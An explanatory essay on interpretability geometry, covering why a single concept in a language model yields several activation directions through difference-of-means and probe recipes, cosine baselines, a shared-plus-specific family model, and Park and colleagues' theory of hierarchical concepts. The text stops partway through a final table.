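# Hierarchical and Categorical Concept Geometry as an Explanation for Many Directions per Concept

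## How one concept can yield several directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for the token, called its activation. Researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running sum that all the layers read from and write to. The model's design fixes the number of entries in the vector, d, which is often 4,096 and is 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

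Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. Activations for cheerful sentences lie on average to one side of activations for gloomy ones, and a vector from the gloomy side to the cheerful side is a concept direction for mood. A direction for truth might serve as a lie detector, and a direction for refusal (a chat model's behaviour when it declines a request) gives some control over when the model declines. But researchers who extract a direction for one concept from two different sets of examples often get two vectors that point in quite different directions, and both work. It is then unclear which vector, if either, is the concept's direction.

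### From examples to a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Collect some examples that show the concept and some that lack it, record their activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes how to detect a concept in a new input by projecting the input's activation onto the direction v. The further the activation lies along v, the more the input exhibits the concept.

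The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples. These weights form a vector with d entries, so researchers also use this vector as a concept direction.

Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the cosine.

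The two recipes can give different directions even on identical data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains this with a distinction from neuroimaging between filters and patterns. A probe's weights are a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers. The concept changes only the first, while an unrelated disturbance changes both, the first five times as strongly as the second. The difference of means points along the first number. The best probe has weights (1, −5), because subtracting five times the second number from the first cancels the disturbance exactly. The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.2, even though they describe the same concept. *How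 Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's representation direction and its probe direction can be almost perpendicular, although they must align closely if both vectors have lengths near 1. Comparisons across contexts therefore have to use the same recipe, because otherwise the angle between two directions may reflect a difference in recipe.

Researchers also use directions to change what a model does. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

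h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation and α sets the strength and the sign of the push.

The obvious score for detection is accuracy, the share of inputs that the direction and its threshold classify correctly. Many studies prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless direction gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the direction ranks the examples backwards. If a new context shifts all activations along the direction by the same small amount, accuracy drops because the old threshold is in the wrong place, but AUROC doesn't change.

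### One mood, two directions

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), for example, extracted a direction for happy versus sad in two ways from models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For text, they wrote 100 pairs of short prompts such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", took the last token's activation in each prompt, and averaged the differences within pairs. For images, they made 100 pairs by editing a picture so that the person in it looked happier or sadder, averaged each image's activations over all its tokens, and then averaged the differences within pairs.

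In the middle layers of one of these models, UniAR, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees. Yet either vector could largely replace the other. Zeng and colleagues steered outputs in each medium with the vector from the other medium and had another model judge which outputs looked happier or sadder. Averaged over three models and several ranges of layers, the substituted vector achieved about 95% of the score of the medium's own vector in both directions.

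The example is a flawed test because the two extractions differ in how they pool tokens as well as in medium. It still shows that the concept accounts for only a small part of an activation. In UniAR, happy images were on average over ten times as far from happy sentences as from sad images. Text and images occupy separate regions, but the happy–sad vectors in the two regions tend to point the same way.

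### What counts as a low cosine

Whether 0.47 is high or low depends on what one expects by chance. Unlike in three dimensions, almost any two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) treats this in mathematical detail, and *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation of how close to perpendicular they are. Take two random vectors of length 1. Because no direction is special, we can rotate the axes until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

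At d = 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 13 standard deviations above the mean of zero, yet it means that only 4% (0.2 squared) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Two concept directions can therefore be far more similar than two random vectors and still be mostly different. For 768 dimensions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.036, with more than 99.7% of random pairs between −0.108 and 0.108.

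This yardstick assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations are not spread evenly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen activations in five families of language models and found that it exceeds 0.85 at mid-depth in every model. Much of this similarity comes from an offset common to all activations. Subtracting one mean from another cancels the offset, so a difference of means is less affected.

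Activations also vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, though in others it takes hundreds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, the effective dimensionality of the data was below 100 in Llama's 8,192-dimensional space. If concept directions mostly lie within 100 dimensions, the cosines that arise by chance have a standard deviation nearer 0.1 than 0.01, and a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from zero.

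Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of random baseline matters when judging cosine similarity. They compared a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.014, about what the formula predicts. Directions drawn from the eight dimensions along which activations varied most had a standard deviation of 0.34, close to 1/√8. For the third kind, they applied the same difference-of-means method to the original pairs of examples, but randomly flipped which member of each pair counted as positive. The standard deviation was then 0.58, and a quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector.

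The last comparison is severe, because both vectors come from the same pairs, whereas two directions from different contexts come from different examples. Still, it shows that "13 standard deviations from chance" does not prove that two directions share a concept, because they may share only the few dimensions in which everything varies.

### Three senses of "equally accurate"

The other half of the puzzle is that the two directions work about equally well, which can mean three different things. We can test each direction on the context it came from, test each on the other's context (which measures transfer), or score both on a common test set. The directions can do well on any one of these tests and badly on the other two.

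A probe's success in the context it was trained on is the easiest kind to get and the least puzzling. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained probes to detect whether an object was present in simulated street scenes, one on scenes with and without a pedestrian and another on scenes with and without a traffic barrel. In most of their models, the two probes resembled each other more than they resembled probes for other concepts. In InternVL3.5, the resemblance was much weaker, although both probes performed well. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that this model encodes which object is present more than whether any object is present. If they are right, the two directions represent two different concepts, so it isn't surprising that they differ. We can't tell from the probes' equal accuracy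 in their own training contexts whether their directions are related.

Whether direction A transfers to context B depends on its cosine with the line joining the means of B's negative and positive examples, and on how far apart those means are relative to the scatter of the examples. Projecting onto A multiplies the gap between the means by that cosine, so at a cosine of 0.2 a fifth of the gap remains. Suppose the scatter is bell-shaped and the same in every direction. If B's two classes are ten standard deviations apart along their own line, they are two apart along A, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. If they start five apart, they end up one apart, and the AUROC falls to about 0.76. Along B's own line, the classes would look almost perfectly separated in both cases. Low cosine and good transfer can therefore coexist when a concept's classes are very well separated, and we need to explain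 why transfer holds between some contexts and fails between others. Ying and colleagues found both outcomes with truth probes, which had an AUROC above 0.95 in their home contexts and transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed on certain kinds of lying.

Multiple directions are hardest to explain when two vectors at a wide angle correctly classify the same test set. This is geometrically possible. If A and B are perpendicular, the line between the two class means can run halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. With five mutually perpendicular directions, the line can still have a cosine of 0.45 to every one. Ying and colleagues extracted five such truth directions, each accurate across all their domains. We still have to explain why the model spreads the difference between true and false over several dimensions when one would be enough.

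Researchers also need to check whether different directions for a concept are equally accurate on a common test set. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 directions for a model's sense that someone is testing it, varying only the wording that framed the task, and scored them all on the same 400 items. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37, and their scores differed enough to reverse the apparent trend with model size. Following the practice of the field, Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so a direction and its exact opposite, which have a cosine of −1, count as equally accurate.

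Steering success has to be tested separately, because none of the three detection tests establishes it. A direction can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. When Ying and colleagues steered with their most general truth direction, performance got slightly worse, while narrower directions improved it. Directions can also have similar steering effects without being close in angle. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors found by numerical optimization with difference-of-means vectors and found absolute cosines of at most 0.04, with comparable effects on behaviour. The refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and produce similar refusal rates.

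### Candidate explanations

The directions may form a family, each combining a component shared across all contexts of the concept with one specific to a single context. Alternatively, the low cosine may be misleading, either because cosine gives weight to dimensions in which activations barely vary or because the estimates are noisy. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different sets of 500 comments from one dataset had an average cosine of only 0.25. Or the space may contain several directions that have the same effect without necessarily sharing a component. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets distinct steering vectors with indistinguishable effects on behaviour this way. These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and all three could contribute to the angle between a single pair of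 directions.

Some of the evidence for families comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Each entry, or latent, has a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction and an activation strength that is zero for most inputs. If a concept has a shared part and context-specific parts, some latents should fire in all of its contexts and others in only one.

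## What a family of directions predicts

The simplest family of directions has two contexts, A and B. The concept shifts the average activation by u + s_A in context A and by u + s_B in context B, where u is the shared component and s_A and s_B are the context-specific ones. Assume that all three vectors are perpendicular to one another, that s_A and s_B have the same length |s|, and that individual activations scatter around their averages by the same amount σ in every direction. Real activations badly violate the last assumption, but it simplifies the arithmetic. Given enough examples, the difference of means recovers u + s_A in context A and u + s_B in context B.

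### Cosine and transfer

The cosine is the dot product of the two shifts divided by the product of their lengths. Only u contributes to the dot product, because each specific component is perpendicular to everything in the other shift. The dot product is therefore |u|², and each shift has a squared length of |u|² + |s|², so

cosine = |u|² / (|u|² + |s|²)

The cosine falls from 0.5 when the specific components are as long as the shared one to 0.1 when they are three times as long.

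Accuracy depends on d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two classes along the direction in use, in units of σ. A direction's d′ on its own context is the length of the shift divided by σ. As before, projecting onto the other context's direction multiplies the gap by the cosine, so for shifts of equal length

d′ on the other context = cosine × d′ on its own context

If the scatter is bell-shaped and the threshold lies midway between the two averages, the accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) derives the matching error rate, Φ(−d′/2).

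Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove the same rule for transfer. In their example, a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, then classifies blue ones. Its d′ on the blue shapes is the length of the shift for blue shapes times the cosine, divided by the scatter along the probe. In a network they trained on synthetic data, the measured transfer error closely followed the formula.

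If |u| = 1 and |s| = 2, the cosine is 0.2. (These lengths are invented, and the percentages below are calculated, not measured.) At σ = 0.1, each direction has a d′ of 22.4 on its own context, so the classes practically never overlap. On the other context, d′ is 4.5, which still gives 98.7% accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the angle is the same, but accuracy falls to 98.7% on the direction's own context and to about 67% on the other, where d′ is only 0.9.

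| Length of specific component relative to shared | Cosine | Transfer accuracy if own d′ is 4.5 | Transfer accuracy if own d′ is 22.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 96.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 67.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 86.8% |

A family therefore always permits equal accuracy on the contexts the directions came from, whatever the cosine between them. Two directions at a wide angle can replace each other only where the signal is strong. With a weak signal, they still score equally on each other's contexts, but both score poorly. A test set drawn half from A and half from B can hide this, because at σ = 0.5 both directions score 83%, the average of 98.7% on one half and 67.3% on the other.

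Accuracy in the home context is close to 100% in both cases, so it is a poor measure of signal strength. To check the family explanation against a transfer result, researchers need d′, which they can calculate from the class averages and the scatter.

### Lopsided contexts and misplaced thresholds

Transfer accuracy between two contexts can depend on which one the direction comes from, even though the cosine is symmetric. Suppose context B has no specific component, so its direction is u, while A still has |s_A| = 2. With σ = 0.25, B's direction has a d′ of 4 on both contexts and classifies 97.7% of examples correctly in each. A's direction does better than that on A but gets only 81% on B. The cosine, 0.45, doesn't show which direction will transfer better, but under the model it should be the one from the context with the smaller specific component.

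All these accuracies assume a threshold midway between the averages of the context under test. A threshold carried over from another context can fail completely. In the case with |s| = 2 in both contexts and σ = 0.1, transfer accuracy was 98.7%. If all of B's activations are shifted by 0.5 along A's direction, A's threshold puts nearly every example from B in the same class, and accuracy drops to about 50%, while the AUROC stays at 0.999. This displacement is less than a quarter of the length of the concept's shift, and contexts can easily differ by more than that, as Zeng and colleagues' images and sentences did.

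Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by centring the scores on the midpoint of the new context. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) does the same, estimating the midpoint from five labelled images per class. Transfer scores obtained this way show that the direction carries over, but a detector with a fixed threshold could still fail in the new context.

### Why a pooled direction proves little

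One way to look for the shared component is to pool examples from many contexts and extract a single direction from them. That direction could work in every context without being the shared component.

Suppose the concept shifts activations in k contexts along k mutually perpendicular directions, each time by length L. With equal numbers of examples from each context, the pooled difference of means is the average of the k shifts. This average has length L/√k, and each shift's projection onto it also has length L/√k. The pooled direction therefore separates the classes in every context, with a d′ lower than that of the context's own direction by a factor of only √k. With four contexts and a d′ of 6 for each context's own direction, pooling halves d′ to 3 and lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 93.3%. Any one of the four directions would perform at chance in another direction's context.

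Ying and colleagues also found that their truth probes failed to transfer to sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, but that a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. They conclude that domain-general truth directions exist. That is correct if "domain-general" means that one direction works in every domain. But the result doesn't show that the model has a component for truth itself, and they suggest that probes may find the general direction as a superposition of domain-specific ones.

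The simplest version of that suggestion can't explain all their results. If the domain-specific directions are perpendicular, two mixtures of them with positive weights can't be perpendicular, because every term in their dot product is positive. So at most one of the five perpendicular directions that worked in every domain can be such a mixture. Either the domains share something, or each domain has several truth directions of its own that can be combined into different mixtures.

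A better test is to try the pooled direction on a context that contributed no examples to it. If the contexts share nothing, accuracy on that context is 50%, however many contexts are pooled. In a family, the context-specific components average out as the pool grows and the pooled direction turns towards u, so accuracy rises towards a ceiling set by |u|/σ. With |u| = 1, |s| = 2 and σ = 0.5, accuracy on an unseen context is 67% for a direction from one context and 76% for a pool of four, and it approaches 84% as more contexts are added.

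Neuroscientists already use a test of this kind. According to *Neural population geometry* (2021), Bernardi and colleagues introduced a "parallelism score" in 2020, which measures how nearly parallel a variable's coding directions are across conditions. They related it to how well a linear classifier generalizes to conditions outside its training set, in both monkey brain recordings and artificial networks. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) applies both measures to trained networks. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) trains the classifier on three of four positive conditions and three of four negative ones, tests it on the remaining two, and averages the score over all 16 ways of choosing that pair. A direction that merely combines unrelated parts should score at chance on this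 test, even if it does well on every training condition.

### A cosine matrix that follows the tree

A single pair of directions can't test the family model, because the model fits almost any pair. In a space of at least three dimensions, any two vectors of equal length at an acute angle have a vector u that can be subtracted from both to leave remainders perpendicular to u and to each other. With three or more contexts the model can fail, because it requires all the pairwise cosines to be equal if every context has the same u and specific components of equal length.

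In a hierarchy, shifts from contexts in the same group should have higher cosines than shifts from different groups. Suppose each context's shift is u + g + s, where g is common to a group of related contexts, and the squared lengths of the three parts are 1, 1 and 3. Two contexts in the same group then have a cosine of 0.4, and two in different groups have 0.2. Transfer should fall with distance in the same way. If a direction's accuracy is 98.7% in its own context, it should be 81% elsewhere in the group and 67% outside it. Among any three contexts in such a tree, the two lowest cosines must be equal, because whichever context branches off first is equally far from the other two.

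Measurements by Sonthalia and colleagues allow a rough check. They tested whether 46 vision models represent the step from two to three, for example, with the same direction in pictures of dots, spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. They subtracted the vectors of matched images, then measured the cosine between each difference and the average difference for the same kind of picture or for another kind. Across ten concepts, 99.1% of the scores within one kind of picture exceeded a random baseline, compared with only 52.2% of the scores between kinds.

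These scores understate how close the average directions are, because differences between single images are noisy. Dividing each cross-context score by the score within the context under test roughly corrects for this. For the model SigLIP, the corrected cosine is about 0.7 between dots and spheres, which are both collections of objects to count. Fingers have nearly equal cosines with the two (0.33 and 0.35), as a tree requires. Digits have a cosine of 0.41 with spheres but only 0.26 with dots, though sampling error may explain part of this gap, since there were only 100 images for each number and kind of picture. Among truth directions, Ying and colleagues found components shared by overlapping sets of domains, which a tree does not allow.

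Researchers also have to choose the tree before they see the cosines, because almost any matrix will seem to fit a tree chosen afterwards. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) took a direction for correct answers, extracted from the science questions of the ARC benchmark, and tested it on other tasks. The direction raised accuracy on world history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points but gave almost no gain on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. In Qwen and Llama, its cosine with TruthfulQA's own direction was below 0.09 in absolute value. A tree organized by subject would place history far from science, whereas a tree organized by type of task would group the two as factual recall.

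The ARC direction also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a text. *Correctness Is a Direction* attributes such reversals to directions with a negative cosine. The simple family can't produce a negative cosine, since |u|² is never negative, so a clear reversal would need specific components that oppose each other. The HellaSwag result is ambiguous, because even HellaSwag's own direction lowered accuracy in one of the models, Gemma.

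Even a convincing shared component may have nothing to do with the concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted mean differences for six aspects of how a model represents its own state. A single dimension explained 68 to 97% of the variance among them, apparently because all six contrasts involved modifying the prompt. The probes' weight vectors for the same six aspects were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06. A cosine matrix should therefore include unrelated concepts extracted with the same templates. If the truth direction from context A is as similar to the politeness direction from context B as it is to the truth direction from context B, the shared component isn't about truth.

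Templates can also create the appearance of separate branches. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that directions for hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, were largely the same within one dataset and nearly perpendicular across datasets. The paper suggests that the datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or that they may differ in prompts, formatting and labelling. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment in which every type of hallucination appears in every format.

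### Taking the family apart

If a concept has a shared component, removing it should stop the directions from transferring between domains. In the example with |s| = 2 and σ = 0.5, deleting u from the activations leaves s_A and s_B, which are perpendicular, so transfer accuracy falls from 67% to 50%. Accuracy within each direction's own domain falls only from 98.7% to 97.7%. Ying and colleagues report a similar result for truth. After the general directions were removed, the domain-specific directions remained accurate in their own domains but scored near chance in others.

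If researchers estimate the shared component u as the average of the k directions and remove it, the remainders have an average cosine of −1/(k − 1) with one another, or −0.33 for four contexts, whether or not the contexts shared anything. A lack of transfer after the removal is therefore weak evidence of a shared component. Transfer has to be above chance before the removal, and the estimate of u should come from contexts other than those under test. If the contexts share nothing, transfer starts at 50% and stays there after a direction estimated elsewhere is removed.

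Steering with the separate components gives another test. Suppose that in context B the model reads the concept along u + s_B, and that the effect of a push is proportional to how far it moves the activation along that line. If the full directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.2, a push along A's full direction has 20% of the effect of an equally long push along B's. A push of the same length along u alone has 45%, and one along s_A has none. The shared component should therefore steer context B more than twice as effectively as A's full direction does.

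Published experiments have mostly moved whole directions between contexts. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) extracted a direction for prompt authority in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of two tasks, one about colours and one about materials. It copied the activation's component along one of these directions from a high-authority prompt into a matching low-authority prompt, or the reverse, and measured how often the model followed the prompt. The other task's direction had some effect, but the task's own direction had a much larger one. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes a concept in each context. In most models, the directions for one concept had cosines below 0.2 across contexts and kept only 10 to 40% of their alignment when transferred. Both results are consistent with a family of directions, but neither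 experiment tested u and s separately.

Zeng and colleagues' happy–sad vectors fit less well. At the cosine of 0.47 in UniAR, a substituted vector should have about half the effect of the original, far less than the 95% averaged over three models. Saturation may explain the difference, because once a face looks plainly happy, a stronger push adds little to the score, and a vector with half the effect can score nearly as high. Researchers can check this by steering at many strengths and plotting the effect of each vector. In a family with a cosine of 0.2, the foreign vector should produce the same curve as the native one but need five times the strength to reach each point. If both vectors instead have the same effect at every strength, the shared component alone can't account for the effect.

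## The theory of categories as polytopes and hierarchy as perpendicularity

The family model assumes the shared component. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derive a similar structure for nested categories such as animal, mammal and dog. They start by requiring that steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Their argument covers only the last step of a language model, where we can calculate the effect of steering exactly.

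### From context to next token

The final layer turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). The model also holds a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y that could come next. A function called the softmax turns the dot products of these vectors into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The sum cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [P(dog | x) / P(oak | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(dog) − γ(oak))

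Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes these log odds by v · (γ(dog) − γ(oak)), whatever the text was.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the formula doesn't determine the angles between vectors. We can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, without changing any dot product between a token vector and a context vector. Adding the same constant vector to every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

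Suppose two concept directions among the token vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the second coordinate of every token vector by 10 and divide that of every context vector by 10, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine drops to 0.10. The model's output does not change. Since the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine at this layer over the cosine after such a rescaling.

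### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch use meaning to choose the coordinates. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because one word can't undergo both. A causal inner product replaces the dot product and makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular.

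To estimate one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: if we draw a word at random and learn that it is French, we learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice but leaves d scale factors free, and Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for setting them. They set them all to 1, which gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Separable concepts stay perpendicular under every permitted choice of scale factors. Other angles, such as the one between "mammal" and "bird", can change with it.

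An equivalent procedure is to whiten the token vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

The context vectors undergo the opposite rescaling and become ℓ(x). The ordinary dot product of whitened vectors is then the causal inner product. If whitening works as intended, the direction from the token "king" to the token "queen" also moves a context from male to female, so a single direction can then be used both to read a concept and to steer it.

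Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that most were nearly perpendicular to one another after whitening, but most separable concepts were already perpendicular under the ordinary cosine. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened cosine still reflected meaning.

### How a direction gets a length

Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite, so Park and colleagues identify each attribute with the set of tokens that have it. The set for "mammal", for example, includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One attribute is a child of another if its set is a subset of the other's.

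They then define a direction for "animal" as one where adding any positive multiple of it to the context raises the probability of an animal word, without changing any separable concept or any contrast within animals or within non-animals. Suppose "dog" is twice as likely as either "parrot" or "oak". A push towards "animal" may raise the odds of "dog" over "oak" from 2:1 to 6:1, but the odds of "dog" over "parrot" must stay at 2:1. Otherwise the direction would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

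This requirement determines the layout of the vocabulary, as the paper's Theorem 4 states. The push changes the log odds of "dog" over "parrot" by its dot product with g(dog) − g(parrot). This change must be zero, so "dog" and "parrot" have the same dot product with the animal direction, as does every other animal word. By the same argument, all non-animal words share a single value. The vocabulary therefore lies in two parallel sheets, one for animals and one for everything else, with the animal direction perpendicular to both.

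We can move the origin onto the non-animal sheet. Animal words then all lie at the same distance b from it along the animal direction. Park and colleagues define ℓ_animal as the vector of length b in that direction. Any animal word projects onto the direction as exactly ℓ_animal, and any non-animal word projects to zero. The length b also measures the effect of steering, since a push of length 1 along ℓ_animal multiplies the odds of any animal word over any non-animal word by e^b.

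Under this theorem, the words "cat" and "dog" have the attribute "animal" to exactly the same degree. Park and colleagues expect training to produce this only approximately. The words' values should scatter around 0 and b, with a spread that is small compared with b. They also use the average token vector as an approximate origin for all attributes at once, which is reasonable because most words lack any given attribute.

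### Polytopes and simplices

Once attributes have lengths as well as directions, we can add and subtract them. For example, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal is the direction for changing a mammal into a bird. Park and colleagues define the representation of a categorical concept, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, as the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This hull is a polytope whose corners are the members' vectors.

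The definition allows any list, including {dog, sandwich, running}. For more natural categories, the polytope is a simplex, which means that k corners span k − 1 dimensions, so three form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove this for mutually exclusive attributes to which the model can assign any probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, every push along the line towards "fish" would also change the odds of "bird" over "mammal". In a triangle, a push towards the fish corner at right angles to the side joining mammal and bird leaves those odds unchanged. The proof does not require the corners to be equally far apart.

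### Four right angles

The paper's main result, Theorem 8, lists four pairs of vectors that must be perpendicular if all the vector representations exist.

| Part | Perpendicular vectors, with animals as the example |
|---|---|
| (a) | ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal |
| (b) | ℓ_animal and ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal |
| (c) | ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant and ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal |
| (d) | ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal |

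The argument relies mostly on part (a), the right angle between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child. By Theorem 4, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has the same dot product with every mammal word and a single lower one with every other animal word. Adding it therefore makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. Moving along ℓ_animal must not change that relative likelihood. In the whitened space, the direction that changes a contrast between words is also the direction along which their token vectors differ, so a movement that doesn't change the contrast must be perpendicular to it. This step depends on the causal inner product, and the right angle needn't appear in the original coordinates.

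The rest follows quickly. Both ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal are perpendicular to ℓ_animal, so their difference is too, which gives (b). A push towards "plant" doesn't change the odds of birds over mammals either, which gives (c). For (d), Park and colleagues apply Pythagoras to the lengths. The vector for "dog" is then a sum of mutually perpendicular steps:

ℓ_dog = ℓ_animal + (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal)

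Park and colleagues found roughly these right angles for categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such geometry appears "practically everywhere", even where it shouldn't.

### Parents, children and siblings

The paper doesn't ask how many directions one concept can have, but a little algebra on Theorem 8 gives some answers. Because ℓ_parent is perpendicular to ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, the dot product of parent and child is |ℓ_parent|². Dividing by both lengths gives

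cos(parent, child) = |ℓ_parent| / |ℓ_child|

A child's vector is therefore never shorter than its parent's, and the more distinctive the child is, the lower the cosine between them. Cosines multiply down the tree. If each step has a cosine of 0.5, the cosine is 0.25 across two steps and 0.125 across three. A researcher who uses only dogs as examples of "animal" could get a vector far from ℓ_animal even in a model that fits the theory perfectly.

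Contrasts between specific examples behave in a similar way. "Dog versus oak" is "animal versus plant" plus a part specific to dogs and a part specific to oaks:

ℓ_dog − ℓ_oak = (ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_animal) − (ℓ_oak − ℓ_plant)

Both specific parts are perpendicular to ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant, by the reasoning behind Theorem 8. If the specific parts are also perpendicular to one another and each is as long as ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant, the cosine between "dog versus oak" and "trout versus fern" is 1/3. If the specific parts are twice as long, the cosine is 1/9. This is the family model again, with "animal versus plant" as the shared component.

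The theorem does not establish that the parts specific to sibling concepts are perpendicular to each other, but the cosine between siblings depends on whether they are. Park and colleagues predict a substantial cosine between ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird because both contain ℓ_animal. That is true if the parts specific to mammals and birds are perpendicular, but those parts can also point away from each other and cancel the shared component's contribution to the cosine.

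Suppose that "animal" has four children whose vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, and that ℓ_animal is their average. Each child then has a cosine of 0.5 with the parent. The difference between any child and the parent is perpendicular to the parent, as the theorem requires, even though the cosine between siblings is zero. The parent here is the pooled direction described earlier, the average of several directions that share nothing. So this perpendicularity isn't evidence that the children have anything in common.

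Theorem 4, taken literally, even supports this arrangement. It implies that ℓ_mammal has a dot product of zero with every word that isn't a mammal, so "parrot" scores no higher on it than "car". If the average vector of the bird words also points along ℓ_bird, then ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird must be exactly perpendicular. The exact theory then predicts that a parent's direction works on all its children, but that a child's direction doesn't help recognize its siblings as animals. The family model instead predicts some transfer between siblings whenever they share a component. If researchers find such transfer, the exact version of Theorem 4 can't explain it.

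### How the choice of negatives turns a direction

Every difference of means needs negative examples, and changing them changes the direction even if the positive examples stay the same. The effect is easiest to calculate in a regular simplex, where all the corners are equally far apart. Assuming a regular simplex goes beyond what Park and colleagues prove, but it makes a natural baseline.

If four classes lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, "mammal versus bird" and "mammal versus fish" run along two edges that meet at the mammal corner. Each face is an equilateral triangle, so the angle between these directions is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. Edges that share no corner are perpendicular. If the negative examples come equally from the other three classes, the direction runs from the centre of the opposite face to the mammal corner.

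| First direction | Second direction | Cosine |
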